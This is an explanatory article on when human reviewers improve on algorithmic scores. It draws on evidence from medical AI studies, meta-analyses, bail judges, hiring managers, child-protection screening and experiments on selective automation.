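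The purchasing manager's equivalent of a broken leg might be private information about a fire last night at the supplier's only factory. In a 1989 paper, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust accepted that a clinician could beat a formula by spotting a rare fact. But they concluded that judges are more accurate overall when they rely on the formula alone, because clinicians left to themselves "identify too many 'exceptions'" (quoted in CogSci Summaries).

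A reviewer who knows something useful about some cases can still make decisions less accurate overall if she also overrides the score on hunches. Suppose the manager overrides the 85% accurate score for 40 suppliers. For 15 of them she knows something decisive, and she is right every time. For the other 25 she follows a hunch that is no better than picking suppliers at random, so she corrects only three or four errors. In total, 18 or 19 of her overrides are right and 21 or 22 are wrong, so the department would have done slightly better by following the score.

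### Why each side has to correct the other

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, set out the formal conditions for complementarity, where the person and the AI together beat either one alone. They record whether three answers to each case are right: the person's own answer, the AI's answer and the final decision. Two of their conditions do most of the work:

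- **Human correction:** when the final decision follows the person against the AI, the person is right more than half the time.
- **Algorithmic correction:** when the final decision follows the AI against the person, the AI is right more than half the time.

Suppose the final decision keeps the shared answer whenever the person and the AI agree. Campagner and colleagues prove that complementarity then requires both conditions, and that the two together guarantee it. The final decisions differ from the AI's only where they followed the person, so they are more accurate than the AI's only if the person was usually right in those cases, which is the break-even condition. Similarly, they are more accurate than the person's own decisions only if the AI was usually right in the cases where the two disagreed and the final decision followed the AI.

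An organisation only needs to compare its review process with the score or the staff, whichever is more accurate overall. If the score is more accurate, any process that beats it also beats the staff, so the organisation only needs to check whether its reviewers are right in most of their overrides.

Campagner and colleagues cite a theorem by Kenny Peng, Nikhil Garg and Jon Kleinberg, which shows that when a person and a model disagree, a rule based only on each one's overall accuracy cannot, in general, make decisions more accurate than either would alone. The person has to use information about the case itself, such as a fact the model lacks or a well-founded sense of how sure to be.

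Human review also helps more when the person and the AI make different errors. Suppose the AI score is right about 850 of 1,000 suppliers, and the manager working alone would be right about 800. If she reads the same accounts and payment records that the model uses, she and the model will often be wrong about the same firms.

| | Mostly shared errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 110 | 30 |
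| Only the manager right | 40 | 120 |
| Only the score right | 90 | 170 |
| Correct decisions if the right side won every disagreement | 890 | 970 |

Independent errors raise the maximum number of correct decisions from 890 to 970 and make it easier for the manager to improve on the score. When errors are mostly shared, the score is right in 90 disagreements and the manager in 40, so she must be more than 2.25 times as likely to override the score when she is right as when she is wrong. When errors are independent, about 1.4 times as likely is enough. But she is still wrong in most disagreements, and if she overrides the score in all of them, the number of correct decisions falls from 850 to 800.

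### Seven sets of medical decisions

Campagner and colleagues apply the conditions to data from seven medical studies. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Five studies used a simulated AI, and the other two, which covered spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, used a real one. The table's last three columns are calculated from the published counts.

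| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | AI errors corrected (c) | Right AI answers overturned (o) | Break-even o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% | 16% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% | 12% |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% | 10% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% | 9% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% | 16% |
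| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% | 16% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% | 25% |

The AI helped the clinicians in all seven studies, but clinicians using the AI were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone only in the last three. In those three, the clinicians alone were already slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians, and their changes made its answers less accurate.

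Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong algorithm discourages people from correcting it, but their counts don't fit that explanation well. In the four studies where the AI was better, clinicians whose first answer was right kept it against a wrong AI 85–91% of the time, more often than in two of the three successful studies. The damage came from clinicians rejecting correct AI answers. In the same four studies, clinicians whose first answer was wrong kept it against a right AI 59–84% of the time, compared with 23% for colorectal lesions and 19% for spinal X-rays.

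The main problem in the four unsuccessful studies was therefore that clinicians relied too little on the AI. The procedure may have encouraged this, because clinicians committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. A dominance trap could still exist elsewhere. To test for one, researchers would have to show similar reviewers a weaker and a stronger AI on the same cases, and these seven studies differ in too many other ways to provide that comparison.

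The advice to look for uncorrelated errors also doesn't reliably predict when clinicians and an AI will be more accurate together. On the spinal X-rays, both were wrong in 14 of 288 cases, almost exactly the number expected if their errors were independent. Campagner and colleagues attribute the large gain to this independence. But errors on the knee scans were also close to independent, and there the combination was less accurate than the AI alone. On the colorectal lesions, the clinicians and the AI shared about twice as many errors as expected by chance and still did better together. Different errors make improvement possible, but the clinicians still had to defer to the AI when it was right and they were wrong.

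Clinicians in the X-ray study also did not always follow the rule that the final decision should keep an answer the human and the AI share. In 16 cases they abandoned a right answer that the AI had confirmed, and in ten they reached the right answer after both they and the AI had been wrong. Campagner and colleagues therefore give a more general condition, which the study easily met: the net gain from settling disagreements has to exceed the net loss from abandoning shared answers.

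### What 106 experiments found

Seven studies are too few to show what usually happens. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Most of the systems were older predictive models, not generative AI, so the results are partly out of date. But they are more relevant to supplier and credit scores, many of which still come from predictive models, than to chatbots.

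Vaccaro and colleagues express each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual results). A g of 0.5 means that one average is half a standard deviation above the other.

| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Together, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
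| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, people did better at the task with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so this is mostly evidence about people who receive advice and can reject it.

Part of the contrast between the last two rows comes from the benchmark, which is whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The rows therefore exaggerate how much better people work with weak AI than with strong AI. Where the person was better alone, +0.46 means only that AI help improved on the person's own performance. Where the AI was better alone, its help improved the person's performance by more (+0.74), but not enough to match the AI alone.

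Two experiments by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues show the contrast with the AI's accuracy held constant. Participants used the same interface to identify fake hotel reviews or classify images of birds.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but how often each is right when they disagree may also explain some of the difference. If people and the AI made independent errors, they would disagree on about 48 of every 100 hotel reviews, and the AI would be right in 33 of those cases. They would disagree on about 36 of every 100 bird images, and the people would be right in 22. People who always kept their own answers would therefore be right in most disagreements about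 birds, but in less than a third of those about hotels. Even so, the participants must have decided case by case when to trust the AI on birds, because always keeping their own answers would have left their accuracy at 81%.

The type of task also mattered. The average effect of combining people and AI was negative (−0.27) when people chose between set options, as they do when accepting or rejecting a supplier. It was positive (+0.19) when people created something, such as a text or an image, but that average came from only 34 results and could have been due to chance.

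### Explanations, confidence and feedback

Designers often try to improve review by showing the AI's confidence level or an explanation of its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, and suggested that researchers focus elsewhere.

The average result for explanations may combine two opposite patterns, depending on whether people learn the correct answer after each case. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included such feedback. When people had explanations without feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (−0.31). When they had both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (+0.30), though the uncertainty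 range for that estimate includes zero.

An explanation can sound equally convincing whether the AI is right or wrong. Only someone who sees the outcomes can learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany errors. However, the positive figure is based on 24 results, and none of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so other differences between the studies may explain it. A buyer's situation is also very different from that of the participants who had both explanations and feedback. Her feedback on a supplier score comes up to a year late, and only for the suppliers she kept.

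### How far the averages carry

Results varied widely between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only part of the variation. Participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular department. The analysis also leaves out tasks that people and AI can do only together, and the tasks researchers chose may not match those for which organisations use AI.

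Publication bias is less of a worry for the main result, since journals would presumably prefer to publish studies in which combining humans and AI worked. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), the preprint of the same analysis, reports signs that this bias may have inflated the benefit over people working alone. The preprint also argues that an organisation may reasonably keep a reviewer who lowers average accuracy if she prevents rare but very serious errors.

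The losses may also have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. If that had been the start of a trend, later studies should have shown gains.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated an earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.35). Removing unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

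Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, because most experiments didn't measure how the AI performed alone. Without that measurement, an experiment can show that a tool helps staff, but not whether staff improve on the tool. The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, a set-up used in only three experiments in the first analysis. This is a correlation and may reflect other features of the experiments that divided tasks this way. The agents may also have made mistakes that the team missed when checking samples of 30 papers.

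### Checking debt cases with cited evidence

In one recent experiment, human review worked under favourable conditions. If a person is sued over a debt and does not respond, the company that now owns the debt can ask the court for a default judgment, which it may win without a hearing. Court staff are supposed to check first that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, they have about four minutes per case.

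Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. These cases had passed human review without AI. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects of the most serious kind.

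The team then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links to the passages in the case file that support its answer. The team trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of the students, chosen at random, had access to the assistant.

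Averaged over seven requirements, students were right 88.4% of the time without the assistant and 93.7% with it, and they were about a quarter faster with it. The assistant alone was right 92.7% of the time, so students using it did only one percentage point better than it did, a difference that could easily be chance. That is still better than the usual result, in which people working with a stronger AI do worse than the AI alone. With a tool this accurate, a reviewer who catches half its errors will lower overall accuracy if she also overturns more than about 4% of its right answers.

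Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted a few that students working without it avoided. The citations probably helped, because students could check a highlighted date in seconds instead of searching 55 pages of documents for the date of a last payment. They saved the most time on requirements that involved this kind of searching.

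Average accuracy can hide an improvement in catching errors. For example, one requirement is that the amount in the request for judgment must not exceed what the original complaint asked for. The assistant raised the students' accuracy on this requirement only from 90% to 91%, but they caught about 17 of 18 faulty requests with it and 11 without it. Most of this improvement didn't show in the average because they also wrongly rejected slightly more sound requests. The improvement matters more to a defendant facing an inflated judgment than the average suggests.

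Court staff have more experience and less time than these students, and they would use the assistant for months. Worledge and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow with longer use, and they plan a year-long study in the court.

### Looking for errors in published research

AI help made no such difference in another checking task. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave them seven hours to check a published social science paper. The teams had to reproduce its main results from the original data and code, look for errors in the code, and suggest further tests of the findings. Some teams used no AI, and others used ChatGPT however they liked. The AI-led teams had to leave the work to ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper or the code.

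| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without AI. The difference in minor errors was not statistically significant. There is only weak evidence that over-reliance on AI explains the gap in major errors. AI-assisted teams that used ChatGPT less tended to find fewer errors, not more, though the groups were small. Much of the advantage of the teams without AI also came from those using one statistics program, Stata. Participants knew which condition they were in, so those working without AI may have tried harder to show what they could do.

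The experiment took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the 37% figure is out of date as a measure of what AI can do alone. Even then, Brodeur and colleagues regarded it as a lower bound. The result for the assisted teams may stay relevant for longer, since it depends partly on how people divide their attention when they have help.

People can also benefit from AI by doing more than accepting or overriding its answers. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) estimates that working with GPT-4o raised people's performance on a set of problems by 24 percentage points on average. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model of the same generation, raised it by 16 points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were doing more than copying its answers. They could question the model and use a partly wrong reply to reach the right answer.

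The law students could open the cited page, and people working with a chatbot could ask it another question, but a buyer looking at a supplier score can do neither. She sees a single digit and can check it only against what she already knows or can find out herself. Whether her review meets the break-even condition therefore depends almost entirely on how often she has private information about a supplier, and on whether she can leave the score unchanged when she doesn't.

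## What happens when professionals override scores at work

Human review raises accuracy only if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right, but at work nobody can simply count how many are right. When a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. Nor does an employer learn how an applicant with a good score would have done the job after turning her down. Researchers have had to work around these missing outcomes, and their results differ a great deal between courts, hiring and child protection.

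### Some overrides leave no evidence

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants and the judge detains 12 of them anyway. The court will find out how the other 88 behave, but it can't learn whether the 12 would have missed their court dates if released. If the judge instead releases someone the algorithm recommended detaining, the court soon learns whether that person turned up. An audit that used only observed outcomes would therefore test her lenient overrides but none of her harsh ones.

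*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) shows how much the missing outcomes for detained defendants matter when comparing judges with an algorithm. The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. If every detained defendant would have misbehaved after release, the data are consistent with none of the judges doing worse than the algorithm. If no detained defendant would have misbehaved, 98% of the judges did worse.

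These judges receive a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommends detention for anyone with a 6 on the second score, which is about 16% of defendants. The judges do pay attention to the recommendation, since release rates drop by nearly 14 percentage points where it changes from release to detain. But they released 54% of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

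### Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate

A judge may override an algorithm even when she agrees with it about which defendants are riskiest. Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining the riskiest 160 of 1,000 defendants. A stricter judge who accepts its ranking might detain the riskiest 250. The people she releases will probably behave better on average than those the algorithm would have released, even though she ranked the defendants no better than it did. A fair comparison would set her results against the algorithm's when it also detains 250.

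Angelova and colleagues therefore define the effect of a judge's overrides like this:

effect = misconduct rate among the defendants she released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. A positive effect means that the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate. Court records provide the misconduct rate under the judge's decisions but not under the algorithm's, because some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail.

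To estimate the second rate, the researchers used the court's rota. The court runs day and night, and the judge on duty hears each case. Among people arrested at the same time and place, the assignment of judges is close to random, so each judge should see a similar mix of defendants. If a judge released 99% of them, their misconduct rate would be almost the same as the whole group's if everyone were released. Other judges release fewer, so the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, fitted a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

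They did this for all defendants, then repeated it for only those with scores below a given cut-off. Each repetition estimates the algorithm's misconduct rate at that cut-off, which is how often people below it would misbehave if the court released all of them. With enough cut-offs, they could compare every judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Finally, they adjusted for chance, which can make a judge with few cases look good or bad.

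| Who goes free | Share released | Misconduct rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (estimated) | 100% | 14.7% |
| Everyone the algorithm recommends releasing (estimated) | 84.5% | 13.8% |
| The people who were actually released | 83% | 15.9% |

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants as the judge did. They found that overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

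Nearly 70% of judges had higher misconduct rates among the people they released than if they had chosen whom to release at random. Random selection would give the average misconduct rate of 14.7%, whatever share of people the court released. The 70% estimate is much less certain than the 90% estimate, with a standard error of 14 percentage points compared with six.

The researchers also point out that the city could lower its misconduct rate by releasing every defendant. But the number of incidents would rise from about 13 to 15 for every 100 defendants, because more people would be free to commit them.

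### How far to believe the result

The method depends on extending a line beyond most of the data, but usually not far, because many judges release a high share of low-scoring defendants. Even when Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that point, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

It also depends on judges trying to minimise misconduct. Legally, they should consider nothing else, but a judge might reasonably worry more about violence than about a missed hearing. The researchers repeated the analysis with each type of misconduct weighted by its cost to society, and 91% of judges did worse. They can't rule out every other motive. Albright's work in Kentucky suggests that judges also respond to the blame they expect, and a judge who detains people to avoid blame would look unskilled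 on this measure.

Money bail makes it harder to say what counts as an override. A defendant who can't pay the bail a judge sets counts as detained in the study. Release therefore depends partly on how much money the defendant has, which may have little to do with risk. Some of the judges' poor performance may come from using money bail rather than from misjudging defendants.

The study also does not show that the algorithm was useless to these judges. It compares judges who had the algorithm's advice with the algorithm alone, and has no group of judges who worked without the advice. The judges might have done even worse without it.

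### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the best 10%, so Angelova and colleagues studied what set the better judges apart by using a broader group, those with at least a one-in-ten chance of matching or beating the algorithm. The misconduct rate under these judges averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, while the rate under the other judges averaged 3.5 points higher.

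Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise, so much of the difference between judges lasted. This comparison was needed because sorting people by their results makes the top group look skilled even if they were only lucky.

The better judges overrode the algorithm at least as often as the others and used the information it had in much the same way. The researchers tested this by training a new model to imitate each group's decisions from that shared information, and the two imitations had nearly identical misconduct rates. The better judges did better than their imitation, while the other judges did worse than theirs. Something outside the algorithm's data was therefore helping the better judges and misleading the others.

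Differences in how judges used the report they all received explain a small part of the gap between weaker and stronger judges. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They gave too little weight to warnings from court staff that did predict it, such as a threat to a victim. Most of the gap remains unexplained.

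The weaker judges also reacted more to vivid events. Sometimes a judge hears the case of a person arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. This says almost nothing about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person. Over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate nevertheless fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly moved. The extra detentions did not measurably reduce misconduct among the people released. (The difference between the two groups is itself only borderline significant.)

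The groups also set different conditions of release. The weaker judges were about ten percentage points more likely to require money bail. The better judges more often ordered drug or alcohol treatment, or supervision by court staff. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, some of the better judges' success came from changing how people behaved rather than predicting it.

An organisation would struggle to pick such people from their CVs. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict who was in the better group. Former police officers were less likely to be in it, but the researchers tested several characteristics, so that result could be due to chance.

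### Hiring managers who made exceptions

Bail judges see many defendants for a few minutes each, and generally decide from the written report before the hearing starts. Hiring managers can interview people, so they might have more to add. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test graded each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst, but managers could hire whom they liked.

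The main measure of success was how long new workers stayed. This is a reasonable measure because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. Introducing the test lengthened job tenure by about 25%, which suggests that the test contained useful information and that managers made some use of it.

Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, where a manager hired someone with a worse grade while a better-graded applicant went without a job. They divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible with those applicants. For example, suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs. A manager who hires one green and one yellow has passed over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is two out of six, or 33%. Across the 445 managers' applicant pools, the exception rate averaged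 22%.

A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6–7% less time than those hired by other managers at the same location. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more should have hired better workers. The test also helped less at locations where managers made more exceptions. Its benefit was about 25% at a location with an average exception rate, but about 9% at one with a rate one standard deviation higher.

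The largest weakness is that the data show hires but not job offers. A manager who offered the job to every green applicant, and hired a yellow only after they all declined, would appear to have made an exception. Jobs that good applicants refuse may also be jobs that people leave quickly, which could produce the same pattern without bad judgement. The result held when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many greens as jobs, which makes forced exceptions less likely but doesn't rule them out.

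Outcomes are missing here too, because rejected applicants have no tenure to measure. The researchers partly addressed this by studying applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Passed-over greens stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and that estimate is imprecise.

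Among the roughly one quarter of workers whose output per hour the firms recorded, those hired by managers who made more exceptions were not noticeably more productive. So these managers don't seem to have been accepting less loyal workers in return for higher productivity. This gives a firm good reason to worry about managers who make many exceptions. But the study can't show that a firm should allow none, because it only compares managers who made more exceptions with those who made fewer.

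### Call screeners who saw the wrong score

Child-protection staff have a different kind of information, because callers tell them what is happening to a child. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers use these reports of abuse or neglect to decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016 they have also seen a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from public records about the family. The county later discovered that a fault had given the model wrong inputs, often zeros where the records showed something else, so some workers had seen the wrong score.

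De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores with the correct inputs and compared them with the scores workers saw. Their data cover 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced. If workers had simply followed the scores they saw, families with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to be investigated, whether or not that score was correct.

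Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, but for only 15% of the others.

Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except at the very top of the scale, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families whose displayed score was correct. At the top, the system labelled some cases as mandatory investigations, which workers could decline only with a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66% of the cases with this label, and 57% of those that had it by mistake. The difference in how well workers caught the two kinds of error may reflect the stakes, since ignoring a child in danger is a worse mistake than sending an unnecessary visitor.

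The study shows that workers kept using other evidence, but it doesn't quite show that they knew the score was wrong, since the call alone may have been alarming enough for them to override it. The study also treats a score as "correct" if it is what the model would have produced with the right data, but a model can be wrong even with perfect data. Checking scores against real events is difficult because investigators only visited the families that workers had selected, so outcomes for the other families are missing. Many of the errors were also small.

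De-Arteaga and colleagues think two features of the job helped. Workers could still open the original records and see facts the model had missed. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. New staff who have always had a score may not do as well.

### Randomised trials in child protection

A randomised trial can show whether a score improves outcomes if those outcomes are visible for everyone. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial involving 4,681 children in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years. The researchers measured outcomes with hospital records, which exist whether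 or not anyone investigated the family.

Children had fewer later hospital visits of the kinds linked to abuse or neglect when their teams could see the score. A combined index of six such measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time if the score had no effect). Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, though this result was weaker (p = 0.068). The researchers chose the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. The number of new reports about the children did not change significantly. Overall, these results provide some evidence of a benefit, but it is fairly weak.

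The teams improved without following the score. Seeing it changed which children they investigated, but they still investigated about 30% of children and did not choose high-scoring children more often. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it had not. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

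Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' notes. The model summarised a family's history but did not use the new allegation. With the score available, teams wrote more about who lived in the home and what had recently changed. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those whose notes contained words like "unclear". The researchers suggest that the score saved teams from piecing together old records and left them more attention for the new report. That fits the evidence, though a reminder to think about family history might have worked as well as the score.

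The law did not allow a test of whether the algorithm would have done better alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated one. They imagined investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Where the algorithm's decision matched the team's, they used the child's real outcome. Where the algorithm would have skipped a child whom the team investigated, they assumed in the algorithm's favour that the child would have been no worse off. For children whom only the algorithm would have investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits.

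Teams with the score did better than the simulated automated system under realistic assumptions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's claim that people and algorithm together would outperform automation is therefore stronger than its evidence on children's health. The comparison was also weak because the simulated system ignored the allegation, which no sensible automated system would do.

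A second trial also found benefits, but this time staff did move towards the score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Some of the fall may reflect that children in foster care are no longer at home for anyone to report, so these reports are a less independent measure than hospital visits.

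### Effects on different groups

Letting people override a score can reduce or increase unfair differences between groups. In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. About a third of the judges had smaller gaps than the algorithm. These judges tended to be the more accurate ones, so the less accurate judges were not trading accuracy for fairness. After a vivid violent case, judges' release rate fell by ten percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants.

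In the Colorado trial, the score seems to have corrected a bias in the teams. Teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a low-scoring Black child than another low-scoring child, while teams with it investigated both groups at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. Grimon and Mills also estimate that following the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated, without a matching reduction in harm.

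De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children after the Pennsylvania hotline introduced its tool. In the second trial, Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears once the comparisons are side by side.

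| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues | Judges with the algorithm, against the algorithm alone | Most judges did worse |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Managers with many exceptions, against managers with few | Many exceptions went with shorter tenure |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Cases with a wrong score, against cases with a right one | Workers often resisted scores that were too low |
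| Grimon and Mills | Teams with a score, against teams without | Children came to less harm |
| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors with a score, against supervisors without | Fewer later reports of maltreatment |

The two trials show augmentation, meaning that people did better with a score than without one. The bail study tests for complementarity, meaning that people with a score do better than the algorithm alone, and finds that it is rare. Both could be true of the same workplace. The bail judges may have improved when they got the algorithm, and the Colorado teams may be no better than a good algorithm that could read the allegation.

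Still, the settings probably differed in how much useful private information people had. The child-protection workers knew about the new allegation, which is often the most important fact in the case, while the judges had a few extra lines in a report. Colorado's workers also knew what the model left out, and therefore what they had to supply themselves. Grimon and Mills suggest that an organisation might even withhold some data from a model to keep this division between model and worker clear.

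More information alone doesn't ensure good overrides, though. The hiring managers had interviews and CVs, yet their exceptions were still associated with worse results. The bail judges all received the same reports, but only some used the extra information well. Being able to ignore irrelevant facts seems to matter as much as having relevant ones.

A lack of feedback may explain why so few people acquire that skill. The managers who chose the workers generally did not supervise them afterwards. Judges could learn that a defendant they released had committed a crime, but not whether a defendant they detained would have done so. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges the characteristics of the defendants they released who later misbehaved. None of these studies varied the feedback, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

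Whether an override helps also depends on the kind of error. Allegheny's faulty scores rested on wrong facts, and a worker could find the right ones in the file. Many of a bail algorithm's errors occur when it rates a defendant as low risk, with good reason, and he misses his hearing anyway. No document available when the judge decided would have revealed the mistake, and a judge who tries to catch such cases will mostly detain people who would have turned up.

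## Choosing which cases a person should review

In the courts, firms and child-protection agencies described above, a person decided every case. An organisation can instead use selective automation, letting the AI decide some cases alone and sending the rest to people. This improves decisions only if the organisation can tell in advance which cases a person will get right more often than the AI.

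### Comparing the person with the AI at each probability

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) offers one way to find those cases. The method starts from a calibrated probability, x, which in their experiment was the chance that a statement was true. If x is 0.9, an AI deciding alone answers "true" and is right 90% of the time. If x is 0.2, it answers "false" and is right 80% of the time. Its accuracy is therefore the larger of x and 1 − x.

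V(x) is the chance that a person gets the case right after seeing x. The rule is then:

automate if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise send the case to a person

An organisation can measure V(x) by showing people the AI's probability on many cases and recording how often they are right at each probability level. It doesn't need to know why they are right or wrong, because V(x) already reflects the combined effect of their private information, biases and effort.

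A perfectly rational reviewer would never do worse than the AI on average, since she could always adopt its answer when she had nothing better. Automation can raise accuracy only because real reviewers are not perfectly rational. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly shows in theory that if people treat information that they and the AI both have as if it were independent, a good enough AI will do better alone than with their help.

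Agarwal and colleagues measured V(x) by recruiting 1,501 Americans online and asking each to judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned a bonus for each right answer. They also saw the probability that each statement was true, as estimated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which had no internet access. People did better than the AI when its probability was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range.

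| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person is right, V(x) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | Automate, answering "false" |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | Send to a person |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | Automate, answering "true" |

At 0.5, where the AI could do no better than toss a coin, people were right 62% of the time.

### Testing the rule

Agarwal and colleagues then tested five arrangements on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under every arrangement. The figure for full automation is calculated from the AI's own answers.

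| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three risk levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | about 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

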